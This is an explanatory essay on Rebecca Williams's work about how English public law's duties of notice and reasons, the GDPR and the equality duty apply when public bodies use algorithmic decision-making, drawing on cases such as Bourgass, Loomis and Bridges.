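# Rebecca Williams on reasons, transparency and disclosure when government uses algorithms

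## Who is Rebecca Williams, and what did the law already require public bodies to explain?

Rebecca Williams is Professor of Public Law and Criminal Law at the University of Oxford. She studies English administrative law, which governs how public authorities use their powers, and how it applies when they use computers to help them decide. Algorithmic decision-making (ADM) includes both systems that make a decision outright and systems that produce a result an official relies on. Judges worked out long ago what a public body must tell a person before it decides against them and, in some cases, what it must explain afterwards. Williams argues that this case law can show how much a public body must disclose when it uses an algorithm.

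Williams studied at Oxford, took her doctorate at Birmingham and taught at Cambridge for four years before returning to Oxford in 2005, according to her biography at Pembroke College, Oxford. She teaches criminal and administrative law and helps run a graduate course that lawyers and computer scientists take together. She also co-wrote two of her three main texts on ADM with people outside law faculties.

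Williams wrote *Automated decision-making in the public sector* (2020), an article for practising lawyers, with Thomas Melham, a computer scientist at Oxford. She wrote *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making* alone, so it is the best source for her own views. The Oxford Journal of Legal Studies published it online in October 2021 and in print in 2022. In February 2022, the journal Data & Policy published *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, in which Williams and nine co-authors from computing and engineering departments try to turn words like "transparency" into enforceable requirements.

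In *Developing Law and Regulation for Technology* (2021), a set of Oxford lecture slides, Williams asks whether the case law on notice could help define the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that data protection law requires people to be given about certain automated decisions. The slides also mention a briefing paper she wrote with Reuben Binns and Lilian Edwards for the Legal Education Foundation's response to a consultation by the Law Commission, which recommends law reform in England and Wales. The Commission has since taken on a project about automated decision-making in the public sector, as Beatrice Wood reported in Local Government Lawyer. In October 2025 Williams spoke at the launch of the Cambridge Handbook of Generative AI and the Law, an event listed on Oxford's OxTalks.

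### Her attitude to automation

Williams wrote the 2021 article after the A-level affair. In August 2020 an algorithm set grades for English school leavers whose exams had been cancelled because of the pandemic, and after a public outcry the government dropped the results and used teachers' assessments instead. Williams still expects ADM to stay in use because it is cheap and public money is short. She also thinks it can be better than leaving decisions to officials, who follow hunches, hold prejudices they may not know about and decide like cases differently. She cites Eren and Mocan's study of juvenile court judges as evidence that a football result can affect a decision.

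Williams gives two reasons to be warier of a machine's mistakes than of a person's. The first is that an official is supposed to judge objectively and falls short by accident, whereas a system that learns from past decisions learns the bias in them too. The second is that a system decides so many more cases than a person that it harms more people even if it gets a smaller share wrong. This second reason holds if the system is compared with one official, but the whole office it replaces may well have decided just as many cases, and then a lower error rate means fewer people harmed. A better version of the argument is that a flaw in a system affects everyone in the same position in the same way, whereas fifty officials would make different mistakes. Williams adds that people can measure bias much more accurately in a system than in a human being, and she thinks this increases the duty to do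 so.

Williams worries that the courts will be too blunt. English judges have tended to find a procedure fairer the more it looks like a court hearing, and a judge who applied that test to ADM could do little except reject it. She recommends that courts learn enough about the technology to say which kind of system suits which kind of decision. She also predicts that claimants will ask courts to review a public body's choice of system. Recommendations and predictions often appear side by side in her text.

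Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, shares her optimism. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, Sales (2025) made much the same point, that software can apply a rule consistently across more cases than any official could remember. He also thought it naïve to suppose that automation will necessarily bring government closer to an ideal of good decision-making, since the push for efficiency may crowd out justice in the individual case.

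### Rules written by people, and models built from data

How much a public body can explain depends a great deal on what sort of system it has bought. Suppose a council offers a hardship payment to people who are struggling with rent. (The scheme and its figures are made up.)

In a rules-based system, someone at the council writes the rules. The program might refuse a claim if savings exceed £6,000, pay it if savings are £6,000 or less and rent takes more than half of income, and send any other claim to an officer. A claimant with £6,400 in the bank would be refused, and anyone who opened the program could find the line that produced the refusal. She could then challenge the refusal, perhaps by showing that £1,000 of the money belongs to her sister.

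With machine learning, the council instead feeds in ten thousand old claims, each marked to show whether it turned out to be false, and the system builds a statistical model of which features tend to go with false claims. It then gives each new claim a score, say 0.81. No official wrote a rule about savings or chose how much they should count, but the score may depend on savings in combination with the postcode, the date of the claim and forty other things. If the council turns people down when they score above 0.8, a rejected claimant knows that her score was too high but not why.

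Williams distinguishes rules-based systems, which people construct from the top down, from machine learning, which works from the data upwards. In deep learning, a form of machine learning, layers of interconnected nodes sit between the input data and the result, which makes the path between them hard to follow. The model also relies on correlations without identifying causes. Williams uses marketing data from the 2016 Brexit referendum, in which HP Sauce was the top brand among Leave voters. A system could predict someone's vote well from the sauce they buy, but a public lawyer would still want to know whether a public authority can properly take that into account.

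Automation can sometimes make decisions easier to scrutinize. To program a rules-based system, officials have to spell out criteria they might otherwise have applied by feel, so a court may have more to review than it would with a human decision-maker. This is partly true of machine learning too. For instance, people choose the labels on the training data, and a court can examine those choices.

British public bodies have used opaque algorithms. Sales gives the example of the Department for Work and Pensions, which used one to decide which claims for universal credit, the main working-age benefit, to investigate.

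### What judicial review checks

In judicial review, a court checks whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether it made the best decision. Williams compares the court to a referee, who steps in because a player has broken a rule rather than because the score is disappointing.

The rules are fairly few. The body must have the power to make the decision, so if the council may pay only its own residents, it must correctly determine who is a resident. It must use its own judgment, so it may not hand the decision to someone else without authority or follow a policy so rigidly that it won't consider making an exception. It must follow a fair procedure and consider everything relevant and nothing irrelevant. Its decision must be reasonable or, in some contexts, proportionate to the aim. Sales gave nearly the same list in 2025, so the rules have changed little since Williams wrote.

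A fair procedure requires an unbiased decision-maker, but in this branch of the law "bias" chiefly means having a stake in the outcome. A model that scores one ethnic group too harshly has no such stake, so Williams thinks the rule against bias is unlikely to help the people the model harms. They would have to rely on other grounds or on equality legislation.

The way courts run judicial review makes early disclosure more important. Sales explains that courts ordinarily hear no oral evidence in these cases and do not order the public body to hand over documents. The body does owe the court a duty of candour, meaning a full explanation of the relevant facts, but that helps only a person who has already brought a claim. Someone deciding whether to bring one has to rely on what the body has told her.

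### Notice before, reasons after

Two separate duties govern what the council must tell her. The duty to give notice means telling a person the case against them early enough for them to answer it. A duty to give reasons, where one exists, means explaining the decision after making it.

Suppose the claimant already receives the hardship payment, and the council suspects that she has savings she did not declare. The council gives her notice by writing to her about this suspicion before it acts, in enough detail for her to reply that the account is her sister's. It gives reasons in a later letter, which explains why it stopped the payment anyway. Although that letter explains a decision already made, it also serves as notice if she can appeal to a tribunal, because it shows her what she has to answer. This is what Williams means when she writes that reasons given after one decision become "more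 akin to notice" at the next stage.

The distinction matters because the two duties are not equally strong. Notice is well established at common law, the law made by judges rather than by Acts of Parliament. Even in closed proceedings, where the state keeps some of its evidence secret, the person affected must often receive the gist, meaning the substance of the case without all the evidence behind it. In *Bourgass* (2015), on which Williams relies heavily, the Supreme Court also insisted on meaningful disclosure to prisoners.

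The duty to give notice has limits. In *McInnes v Onslow-Fane* (1978), boxing's governing body refused a man a manager's licence without giving even the gist of its reasons. According to the notes on the decision in Oxford University Press' *Reasons*, he lost his legal challenge because a refusal of this kind need not rest on any case against the applicant, so there may be nothing to give notice of. At common law, then, a person whose benefit the council stops has a stronger claim to notice than a first-time applicant. An algorithm that screens new applications could fall largely outside the duty unless a statute requires notice.

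### When must a public body give reasons?

English common law imposes no general duty on public bodies to give reasons for their decisions. The UK Supreme Court confirmed this in *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017), and Sales repeated it in 2025. A statute can impose a duty, and courts will usually imply one when the decision-maker acts much as a judge would. Otherwise, the duty arises when fairness requires it in the circumstances, and most of the argument is about when fairness requires reasons.

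The leading case is *Doody*, which the House of Lords decided in 1993. The Home Secretary had fixed the minimum terms that certain life prisoners must serve before they could be considered for release. Lord Mustill reasoned that a prisoner who knows only the facts of his crime and the length of his term has virtually no means of telling whether the process went wrong, so the Home Secretary had to disclose his reasoning. Interests other than liberty can also require reasons. In *Cunningham*, another case in the Oxford University Press notes, a board found that a prison officer's dismissal had been unfair, then awarded him less than half of what an employment tribunal would have given, without explaining why. The officer had no right of appeal, and the Court of Appeal held that the board owed him reasons.

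The standard case on the limits of the duty to give reasons is the High Court's *R v Higher Education Funding Council, ex parte Institute of Dental Surgery* (1993), usually cited by its 1994 law report. The Institute was a postgraduate college of the University of London. In a national assessment of research quality, specialist panels rated it at level 2, which directly affected its government funding. The funding council gave no reasons for the rating, and the Institute asked the court to order it to do so.

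Mr Justice Sedley, who gave the judgment, explained what a duty to give reasons can achieve. The passage is in a digest of the case under the original defendant's name, *Regina v Universities Funding Council ex parte Institute of Dental Surgery*. The duty can focus the decision-maker's mind on the right questions, and it can show the recipient that the body asked those questions and dealt with them conscientiously. It can also "alert the recipient to a justiciable flaw in the process", meaning a mistake that a court could address. Williams relies mostly on this last use, since she wants people to be able to find out what a system took into account and challenge it.

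Sedley J also listed drawbacks, in a passage that the Planning Law Blog (2017) quotes. Giving reasons may unduly burden the decision-maker, force a divided panel to appear unanimous, and require people to explain value judgments that they cannot put into words.

The Institute lost. Sedley J said that public bodies must routinely give reasons for some decisions because of what is at stake, but for others only if something about the particular case triggers the duty. A research rating needed a trigger, such as a result that looked aberrant, and the Institute's rating of 2 was not odd enough. This test is awkward because a person may have to show that a decision looks wrong before she can learn why the body made it.

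Courts have since relaxed it. In *Oakley* (2017), a council's planning committee approved a football stadium on protected Green Belt land against its own officer's advice, without giving reasons. The Court of Appeal required reasons, although it accepted that the decision was not aberrant. The legal scholar Mark Elliott, in Public Law for Everyone's *Oakley v South Cambridgeshire District Council* (2017), thinks it is now enough for a decision to look "suspect", for instance because it departs from the body's own policy. Lord Justice Elias went further in the case, suggesting that the law was moving towards requiring reasons unless a body could justify not giving them, but he did not rule on that basis. Later that year, the UK Supreme Court approved *Oakley* in the *Dover* case but kept the old starting point. It said that the common law should fill gaps only where the legal policy reasons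 for doing so are particularly strong. Strictly, it did not need to decide the point, because the council in *Dover* had already breached a duty under regulations to give reasons.

The Institute had received a number that affected its funding, with no explanation of how it was reached, and people harmed by a risk score could make a similar complaint. Some of Sedley J's objections to requiring reasons look weaker when the number comes from software. A program has no divided panel behind it, and a rules-based system can print the rule it applied with almost no extra effort. Sales makes a similar point when he says that a properly built system can leave an audit trail that helps officials give reasons. The problem of inexpressible judgments is, if anything, worse, since a machine-learning model may contain nothing that an official could translate into a reason. A single score also rarely looks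 aberrant by itself. Sales notes that bias in an opaque system may stay hidden until the system has made enough decisions for a pattern to show, which does little for the people it turns down before then. A claimant who relied on the reasons duty alone could easily lose, as the Institute did, so it makes sense that Williams puts more weight on notice.

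## How much must a person be told to challenge a decision made with an algorithm?

The right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that the UK adapted and kept after Brexit. An organisation must provide this information when it collects someone's data, and again if the person asks. The GDPR does not define the phrase, but Williams argues that courts can take its meaning from the common law of notice, because judges have spent decades deciding how much a person needs to know to answer a case.

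### Three readings of "meaningful information"

The council refused the hardship claimant because she scored 0.81. Goodman and Flaxman thought the GDPR entitled people like her to a full explanation, which would make it hard to use a model that nobody could explain. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017 that they could learn only how the system works in general. The council would have to tell the claimant that the system compares new claims with old ones and refuses anyone above 0.8, but not why she scored 0.81. The GDPR does mention "an explanation of the decision reached", but only in a recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret the law but is not binding.

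Selbst and Powles took the more practical view that a person must be given at least enough information to use her rights, so the amount depends on what she needs to do with it. If she wants to correct the council's figure for her savings, she has to know that the system used the figure and where it came from. Williams comes closest to this reading, and she points out that the EU's data protection regulators also want people to be able to understand the reasons for a decision.

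The practical reading's standard, "enough to use her rights", is nearly as vague as "meaningful". The common law can help, because judges have examined actual letters and forms and ruled on whether the recipient could have answered them.

Williams starts from the idea that nobody can contest a decision without knowing what there is to contest. Judges have applied the same idea to notice, even where the state had far better grounds for secrecy than a council has. She predicts that they will draw on those cases when they interpret "meaningful information", and will also apply the notice rules directly to public bodies that use ADM. It would follow that a public body that must give someone the gist cannot lawfully use a system too opaque to provide it.

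### What counts as the gist

In *AF (No 3)* (2009), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, considered control orders, which restricted the lives of people the government suspected of involvement in terrorism. The government could rely on secret evidence. A lawyer called a special advocate saw that evidence and argued on the suspect's behalf, but normally could not speak to him after seeing it.

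Lord Phillips held that the suspect must know enough about the allegations to give the special advocate effective instructions, but need not know the sources or every detail. If the government alleges that he attended a training camp in a particular place between particular dates, he can look for an alibi. One of the men in the case was told instead that he had "a considerable jihadi pedigree", and he could do little more than deny it. If the open case consists of such general assertions and the secret evidence decides the matter, the hearing is unfair, however strong that evidence is.

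Lord Phillips admitted that disclosure would sometimes not change the result. He still required it, partly because judges cannot reliably tell which cases those are, and partly because people resent losing to a case they never heard. By the same reasoning, a public body could not justify withholding the gist by saying that its model is very accurate.

The Supreme Court's decision in *R (Bourgass) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2015) is closer to ADM. Two prisoners challenged long periods in segregation, which meant solitary confinement. Staff had told Bourgass that he was "an unacceptable risk to other prisoners" and "known as a threat". He repeatedly asked why they suspected him of involvement in an assault that took place in his absence, but they never told him. Lord Reed held that a prisoner must normally be told the substance of the case against him in enough detail to respond, though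 not usually the primary evidence. The prison can disclose less if a fuller account would endanger an informant, prison security or another overriding interest.

The decision to segregate a prisoner depends on a judgment about future risk, not on whether an allegation against the prisoner is true. Risk scores are judgments of the same kind, so *Bourgass* is a better precedent for Williams than *AF (No 3)*. *Bourgass* is also a common law decision, whereas *AF (No 3)* applied the European Convention on Human Rights. Lord Hoffmann agreed with the result in *AF (No 3)* only because he thought he had to follow the European court.

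Lord Reed's remarks on disclosure in *Bourgass* are persuasive but not strictly binding. The prisoners had already won on the ground that prison staff could not authorise segregation beyond 72 hours without an official from outside the prison, and Lord Reed said that this was enough to decide the appeals. Williams also alters his words slightly. He required disclosure of the reasons "why authorisation is sought", and she replaces the last part with "[the decision was made]". He was describing what a prisoner must be told beforehand, while her version reads like an explanation given afterwards. Her main point still holds, but being told beforehand is more valuable to the prisoner because it gives them a chance to change the outcome.

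### "High risk, score 8"

Suppose a prison uses a system that scores prisoners from 1 to 10. Staff want to keep a man in segregation and give him a form that reads "high risk, score 8". This gives him no more to challenge than "unacceptable risk" gave Bourgass. The number may make things worse, because it looks like evidence.

Following *Bourgass*, the prison would also have to tell him the substance of its reasons. It might say that staff believe he arranged an assault in the kitchen on 3 March, that an officer recorded two threats in April, and that the score reflects these and three earlier disciplinary findings. He might then show that he was in hospital throughout the week of the assault, or that a governor later quashed one of the findings. He might also accept the facts and argue that moving him to another wing would deal with the risk.

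He would not need the source code. But if the system uses machine learning, staff might know all sixty inputs and still not know which of them pushed the score up. He could check the list of inputs and correct any errors, but he would not know why they suggest he is dangerous. Williams thinks it "highly likely" that a court would not allow a system this opaque where the law requires that a person be told the gist, and she gives the example of a case about a person's liberty.

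The prison could get around this if staff formed their own view on grounds they can state, disclosed those grounds, and used the score only as support. Williams's prediction therefore matters most when a decision rests mainly on the score, and outsiders will often struggle to tell whether it does. Two American courts have dealt with secret scores and reached different results.

### The Houston teachers

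From 2011 to 2016, the Houston school district judged its teachers partly on scores from the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS) and could dismiss them over the results. The software company SAS Institute produced the scores with an algorithm it treated as a trade secret. According to Education Week (2017), the district itself couldn't see how the company calculated them. Courthouse News found in the case record that the district had a goal of firing 85 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

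The teachers' union and several of its members sued in 2014. They relied on due process, the American constitutional guarantee that the state will not take away certain interests, including some public jobs, without a fair procedure. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court in Texas refused the district's request for summary judgment, which would have ended the due process claim without a trial. Williams quotes the judge's finding that teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation of their EVAAS scores" and so might lose their jobs by mistake.

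The district settled before trial in October 2017, agreeing to stop using the scores and to pay $237,000 towards the union's legal fees (American School & University, *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method*, 2017). The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, took the settlement to mean that the district could no longer dismiss teachers based on such scores, because it had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

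Williams says that the Houston decision bears out her prediction, but it supports her only weakly. A single trial judge found that the teachers had a case worth hearing, under a constitution that does not apply in England, and the case settled before any court ruled that the district had acted unlawfully. The judge's reasoning still fits the law of notice well, because in England as well as in Houston, a teacher who cannot check a score cannot show that it is wrong.

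### Loomis loses

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also driven the car in a shooting, which he denied. The report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the scores when refusing probation and imposed a total of six years' confinement followed by five years' supervision. The company behind COMPAS would not reveal how the tool weighs different factors, so Loomis argued that he could not check whether the court had sentenced him on accurate information.

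In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the state's Supreme Court rejected the argument. Loomis had seen his scores, along with a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how many times the police had arrested him (12). He could check those answers and argue that the scores were wrong. The court added that he and the sentencing judge had the same copy of the report. That is not very reassuring, because it means the judge did not know how the scores worked either. An expert witness had testified that the sentencing court could not tell which population the tool was comparing Loomis with.

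Williams concedes in a footnote that the secrecy argument was "less successful" in Loomis's case, but wrongly says the court did not need to decide it because it was finding for the claimant on other grounds. The court upheld the refusal to resentence Loomis, partly because it rejected his secrecy argument. All seven judges agreed on the result, as the Wisconsin State Public Defender noted in *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). The US Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's page on *Loomis v. Wisconsin* (2017).

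The confusion may have arisen because the court did restrict the use of COMPAS. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they may not let the scores settle whether an offender can live safely in the community. They must also give independent reasons for the sentence, and any report containing the scores must carry written warnings, including one that the company keeps its method secret. These limits help future defendants but did not help Loomis. Williams describes them accurately elsewhere in her article.

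*Loomis* therefore weakens Williams's argument more than her footnote suggests, although it does not defeat it. The sentencing judge said that he would have passed exactly the same sentence without the scores, and the Supreme Court accepted that they had carried little or no weight, so a case in which the score decided the outcome could go differently. The list of 21 answers is a bigger problem for her. Lord Reed did not require disclosure of the primary evidence, so an English judge could well decide that a list of the facts behind a score is the gist, even if nobody can say how the system combined them. That list would be enough for someone who says the police arrested him ten times and not twelve, but it would not tell someone who accepts the twelve arrests why they make him a high risk.

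### From prisons to routine decisions

Lord Phillips tied his ruling to consequences as severe as those of a control order, but most public uses of ADM have nothing to do with prison or terrorism. Williams notes the contrast with *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), in which the Supreme Court did not require the government to give even the gist to an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance and was suing for discrimination. Losing a clearance can end a career, so if the gist is not always available in such a case, people cannot assume they will get it when challenging a decision about a parking permit.

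*Bourgass* carries over more easily, because Lord Reed's reasons apply outside prisons. He relied on the serious effect on the prisoner, on the fact that the information was about him, and on the chance that he could answer it. All three apply to a woman whose housing benefit the council wants to stop because a system has flagged her as a likely fraud. The council also cannot cite national security as a reason to say less. But a council handles thousands of such cases, and a court might accept a short standard letter from it while expecting more from a prison governor. Williams accepts that courts will have to work out how much transparency each context requires, and she offers no test for it.

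A more basic difficulty is that the law of notice developed around allegations, and a statistical score is not quite an allegation. A prisoner accused of assault can show that he was in hospital that day, but he cannot disprove that men with his record tend to reoffend. He can only correct the inputs or argue that he is unlike other men with that record. The Wisconsin court made a related point when it required a warning that COMPAS identifies groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.

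Jennifer Cobbe raises a similar problem about reasons in *Administrative law and the machines of government* (2019), an article on judicial review of automated decisions. She separates an explanation of how a result came about from a reason that justifies it. Suppose the council discovers that the claimant would have scored 0.74 if she lived two streets away. That explains her 0.81 fairly well, but it does not justify refusing her, and an official who gave it as the reason in a letter would risk a legal challenge.

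Cobbe's distinction weakens the idea that software can supply a public body's reasons more than it weakens Williams's argument about notice. The claimant would want to know about the two streets because they are a bad reason for the refusal. But notice cannot turn the explanation into a good reason. If the council wants to defend its refusal, someone there has to be able to say why the postcode should count.

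### The EU court on explanations

The Court of Justice of the European Union has since resolved much of the dispute over "meaningful information" in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, the credit company told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her even suggested her credit was very good.

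The court held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had argued that the GDPR does not go that far. The explanation must let the person understand which of her data the company used and how, and the company cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse. It also cannot just send her the algorithm or a description of every step, because neither would be concise or intelligible. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The hardship claimant, for example, might be told that she would have scored 0.76 with £2,000 less in savings.

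The EU court reached this view by asking what the information is for. People have a right to contest an automated decision, and they cannot do so properly unless they understand the reasons for it. Lord Reed had said much the same about a prisoner's right to make representations. The EU court did not cite English notice cases, but it came to the conclusion Williams thought those cases would support.

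The court also ruled that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the court did not allow such a blanket rule. Under this approach, a judge would at least have looked at the weights in Loomis's case.

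The ruling does not bind UK courts, because it came after the Brexit transition period ended. They may still have regard to it, and have good reason to, since the UK's version of the GDPR uses the same phrase.

### The UK's new rules

The UK has since rewritten the provision central to Williams's discussion of data protection. Article 22 of the GDPR prohibited significant decisions made solely by automated means, with a few exceptions. Williams concluded that a public body would need specific legal authority to automate a decision fully, under a law that included safeguards. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (2026). The new rules generally allow significant decisions to be fully automated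 if the organisation provides safeguards. They remain stricter for especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

For most decisions, this supersedes Williams's conclusion about legal authority, at least under data protection law. A public body still needs the legal power to make the decision and is still bound by the common law rule against handing decisions to someone else.

The safeguards look much like the ones Williams wanted. An organisation must give people information about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and let them obtain human intervention. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, describes the change as a move to "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* (2026). The ICO published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making,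 including profiling* (2026), on 31 March and took comments until 29 May, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* (2026). A right to challenge a decision is of little use to someone who does not know what went into it, so Williams's argument for reading "meaningful information" in the light of notice is as strong under the new Articles as it was under the old one.

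The new Articles also leave gaps that the common law could fill. They cover only decisions made without meaningful human involvement, the same narrower sense of ADM that the ICO uses in *What is ADM?* (2026). If a council officer properly considers each score before refusing a claim, the safeguards do not apply. Williams, following the EU regulators, thought that the right to meaningful information covered these partly automated decisions too, but the EU court's 2025 ruling concerned fully automated decisions and did not extend the right to partly automated ones. The common law duty to give notice applies however much of the work a computer did. The new safeguards also let people challenge a decision only after the organisation has made it, whereas the duty to give notice applies beforehand, so a woman who depends on housing benefit would have a chance to correct the council's mistake before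 her payments stop.

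## What if the supplier keeps the system secret, or nobody can explain it?

The council can tell the hardship claimant why she scored 0.81 only if it knows. The supplier may refuse to reveal how the system works, or the system may be too complex for even the supplier to explain the score. In his November 2025 lecture to government lawyers, Sales treats these as separate kinds of opacity and adds a third, which arises when people cannot read computer code. A court or regulator can overcome secrecy by having someone inspect the system, but this achieves little if that person cannot understand it.

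### Facial recognition in South Wales

The main English case on secrecy is the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020). In 2017 South Wales Police began a trial of AFR Locate, which compared the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist built from the force's own images. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged its use in Queen Street, Cardiff, in December 2017 and at the Motorpoint Arena in March 2018.

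He lost at first instance but won his appeal on three grounds. The force had left its officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where, so it had no proper legal basis for interfering with people's privacy. Its data protection assessment was defective as a result. It had also breached the public sector equality duty in the Equality Act 2010, which requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, among other aims.

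Bridges did not allege that the software was biased, and nobody had evidence that it was. The lower court thought this gave his complaint "an air of unreality". The Court of Appeal replied that this had the order backwards, because the duty exists to make public bodies find out whether the software is biased. They must take reasonable steps to find out before they adopt a policy and for as long as they follow it, and they cannot delegate the job.

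Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, gave evidence that a face recognition system can make more mistakes about a group if its training images are unbalanced. South Wales Police did not know what images the supplier, NEC, had used. A witness from NEC's group of companies said the images included roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but their precise makeup, scale and sources were commercially sensitive. The court declined to choose between the two witnesses. It thought the supplier's secrecy might be understandable, but held that such secrecy "does not enable a public authority to discharge its own, non-delegable duty".

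The force also pointed out that two people, at least one of them a police officer, had to agree with a match before anyone approached a member of the public. The judges were not persuaded, because people misidentify strangers too, and checking one match at a time would not reveal whether the software was worse at recognising some groups than others.

Under *Bridges*, a public body cannot use its supplier's secrecy to excuse its own ignorance. The ruling does much less for the person being filmed. The court declared that the force had acted unlawfully, but it did not order anyone to show Bridges the training data. The equality duty alone would let a force learn all about a system in confidence without telling the public. The duty also concerns characteristics such as race, sex and disability, so it helps little against a system that is equally unreliable for everyone.

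### What 290 alerts can show

The force did have some figures, which Williams gives in her article. Dominic Edgell, a police constable, had reviewed the alerts from about a year of deployments.

| | Alerts | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 188 | 64 | 124 | 34% |
| Women | 102 | 18 | 84 | 18% |
| All | 290 | 82 | 208 | 28% |

Edgell concluded that he had seen no bias. This is surprising, because the table showed that an alert about a man was almost twice as likely to be right as an alert about a woman. The gap arose partly because many of the false alerts about women matched them to the same two people. The industry calls such people "lambs" because their features are so generic that they resemble many others.

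But the table does not prove bias either. The last column gives precision, the share of alerts that are correct, which depends on how many wanted people walk past as well as on the software. Suppose 50,000 men and 50,000 women pass the camera, and the software wrongly flags one in a thousand, or 50 of each. If the crowd includes 60 wanted men and 20 wanted women and the software spots half of each group, it makes 30 correct alerts about men and 10 about women. Its precision is then 38 percent for men and 17 percent for women, close to the real figures, even though its error rates are the same for both sexes.

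To detect bias, the force would need to know how often the software wrongly flagged the men and women who passed, and how many wanted people of each sex it missed, but it could calculate neither. If 20 wanted women walked past, 18 correct alerts would be an excellent result, but if 60 did, the software missed most of them. Nobody knows how many did, because the force protected people's privacy by deleting their data almost immediately if they triggered no alert. Even if it had kept the footage, someone would still have had to identify the wanted people the software missed.

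The figures on ethnicity are even less useful. Edgell classed 98 percent of the correct alerts and 98.5 percent of the wrong ones as "white north European". That leaves about five alerts for everyone else, far too few to compare.

### The kitemark

Williams thinks it may be commercially unrealistic for a public body to obtain the training data under its contract with the supplier. The public body could accept the supplier's description of the data, but then it would have to trust the supplier. She recommends that a regulator inspect the data in confidence, as the patent office does with sensitive material, and award a "kitemark", named after a British mark of product quality. A public body that used a certified system would comply with the equality duty. The EU court took a similar approach to trade secrets in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where it wanted a regulator or judge to see the disputed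 information first.

Her emphasis on the training data comes partly from a misreading. She quotes the court as concluding that anyone checking for bias would need "as a minimum" to know the makeup of the data, but in that passage the court was summarising Jain's evidence. The court's own criticism was that the force had never satisfied itself about bias, "either directly or by way of independent verification", which leaves room for methods that don't require seeing the training data. For example, a tester could recruit volunteers of known sex and ethnicity, put some of them on a watchlist, have them all walk past the camera, and count the misses and false alarms in each group. The National Physical Laboratory has since tested police systems and found no statistically significant differences by age, gender or ethnicity at the settings the police currently use, according to techUK's *Home Office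 launches consultation on legal framework for police use*.

This kind of test is harder to run on a fraud score, because a council that refuses a claim may never learn whether the claim was honest, whereas the tester of a watchlist knows which volunteers are on it. For a fraud score, an inspector with access to the data and the model would be more useful.

Williams is too quick to say that using a certified system would amount to compliance. The equality duty is a continuing one, and the public body cannot pass it to a regulator. NEC's witness said that the company typically released a new version of its algorithm every year, and a police force can change how close a match must be to trigger an alert. The force would therefore have to check that the certificate covered the version and settings it was using. A certificate would be good evidence that a force had met the duty, but the force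 would still have to consider the matter itself.

Sales's *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and the Law* (2021) proposes something more ambitious, an expert commission of coders assisted by lawyers and ethicists. It would also see commercially sensitive code in confidence, but it would hear from interested groups, publish as much as it could and answer technical questions referred by courts. Sales admitted that it would be expensive and that it would mean one expert elite monitoring another. At the time, he thought the common law was too slow to play a major role. In *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (2025), he expected judges to do more, because the UK relies on existing law and non-binding guidance. He contrasted this with the EU's AI Act, which requires suppliers of high-risk systems to guard against bias in their training data and to design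 systems whose results public bodies can understand. His lecture three months later mentioned the commission only in a footnote.

The government is now planning something close to a kitemark for police technology. On 4 November, the Home Office promised in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that police technologies would have to undergo rigorous, independent testing for bias. It also promised a watchdog that could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using them. According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), the proposed framework would also cover other public bodies, but only when they use biometrics, facial recognition and similar technologies, so it presumably wouldn't cover a council's fraud score.

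William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, oversees police use of these technologies. He welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked who would judge whether a particular technology works and is acceptable, and how national standards would emerge. When he wrote on 17 November, the government had not yet put the necessary bill before Parliament.

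Even a good certification scheme would help the public body more than the person it makes a decision about. Suppose a regulator certified that the council's fraud model was equally accurate for men and women. The council could cite the certificate to the hardship claimant, but she still would not know why she scored 0.81 or whether the council had her savings right. Certification addresses the question in *Bridges*, which was whether the police had made proper checks, but it does not give the person affected the gist of the decision.

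Some of the changes to court procedure that Sales suggests would help her more directly. Judges could require a public body to explain its system once there are signs of a systemic problem, since it holds information she lacks. The duty of candour could apply before she brings a claim. Courts could also let a restricted group see confidential code, as they do in competition cases. If that group excluded her, though, she would be in much the same position as the terrorism suspect whose special advocate could not discuss the secret evidence with him.

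### What automation can make clearer

Williams points out that a court can review the choices people made in building a deep-learning model, even though no inspector can make the model itself simple. For example, if staff had labelled the council's old claims as false whenever the claimant missed an interview, the model would have learned to predict missed interviews, and a judge could see that problem without understanding anything else about the model.

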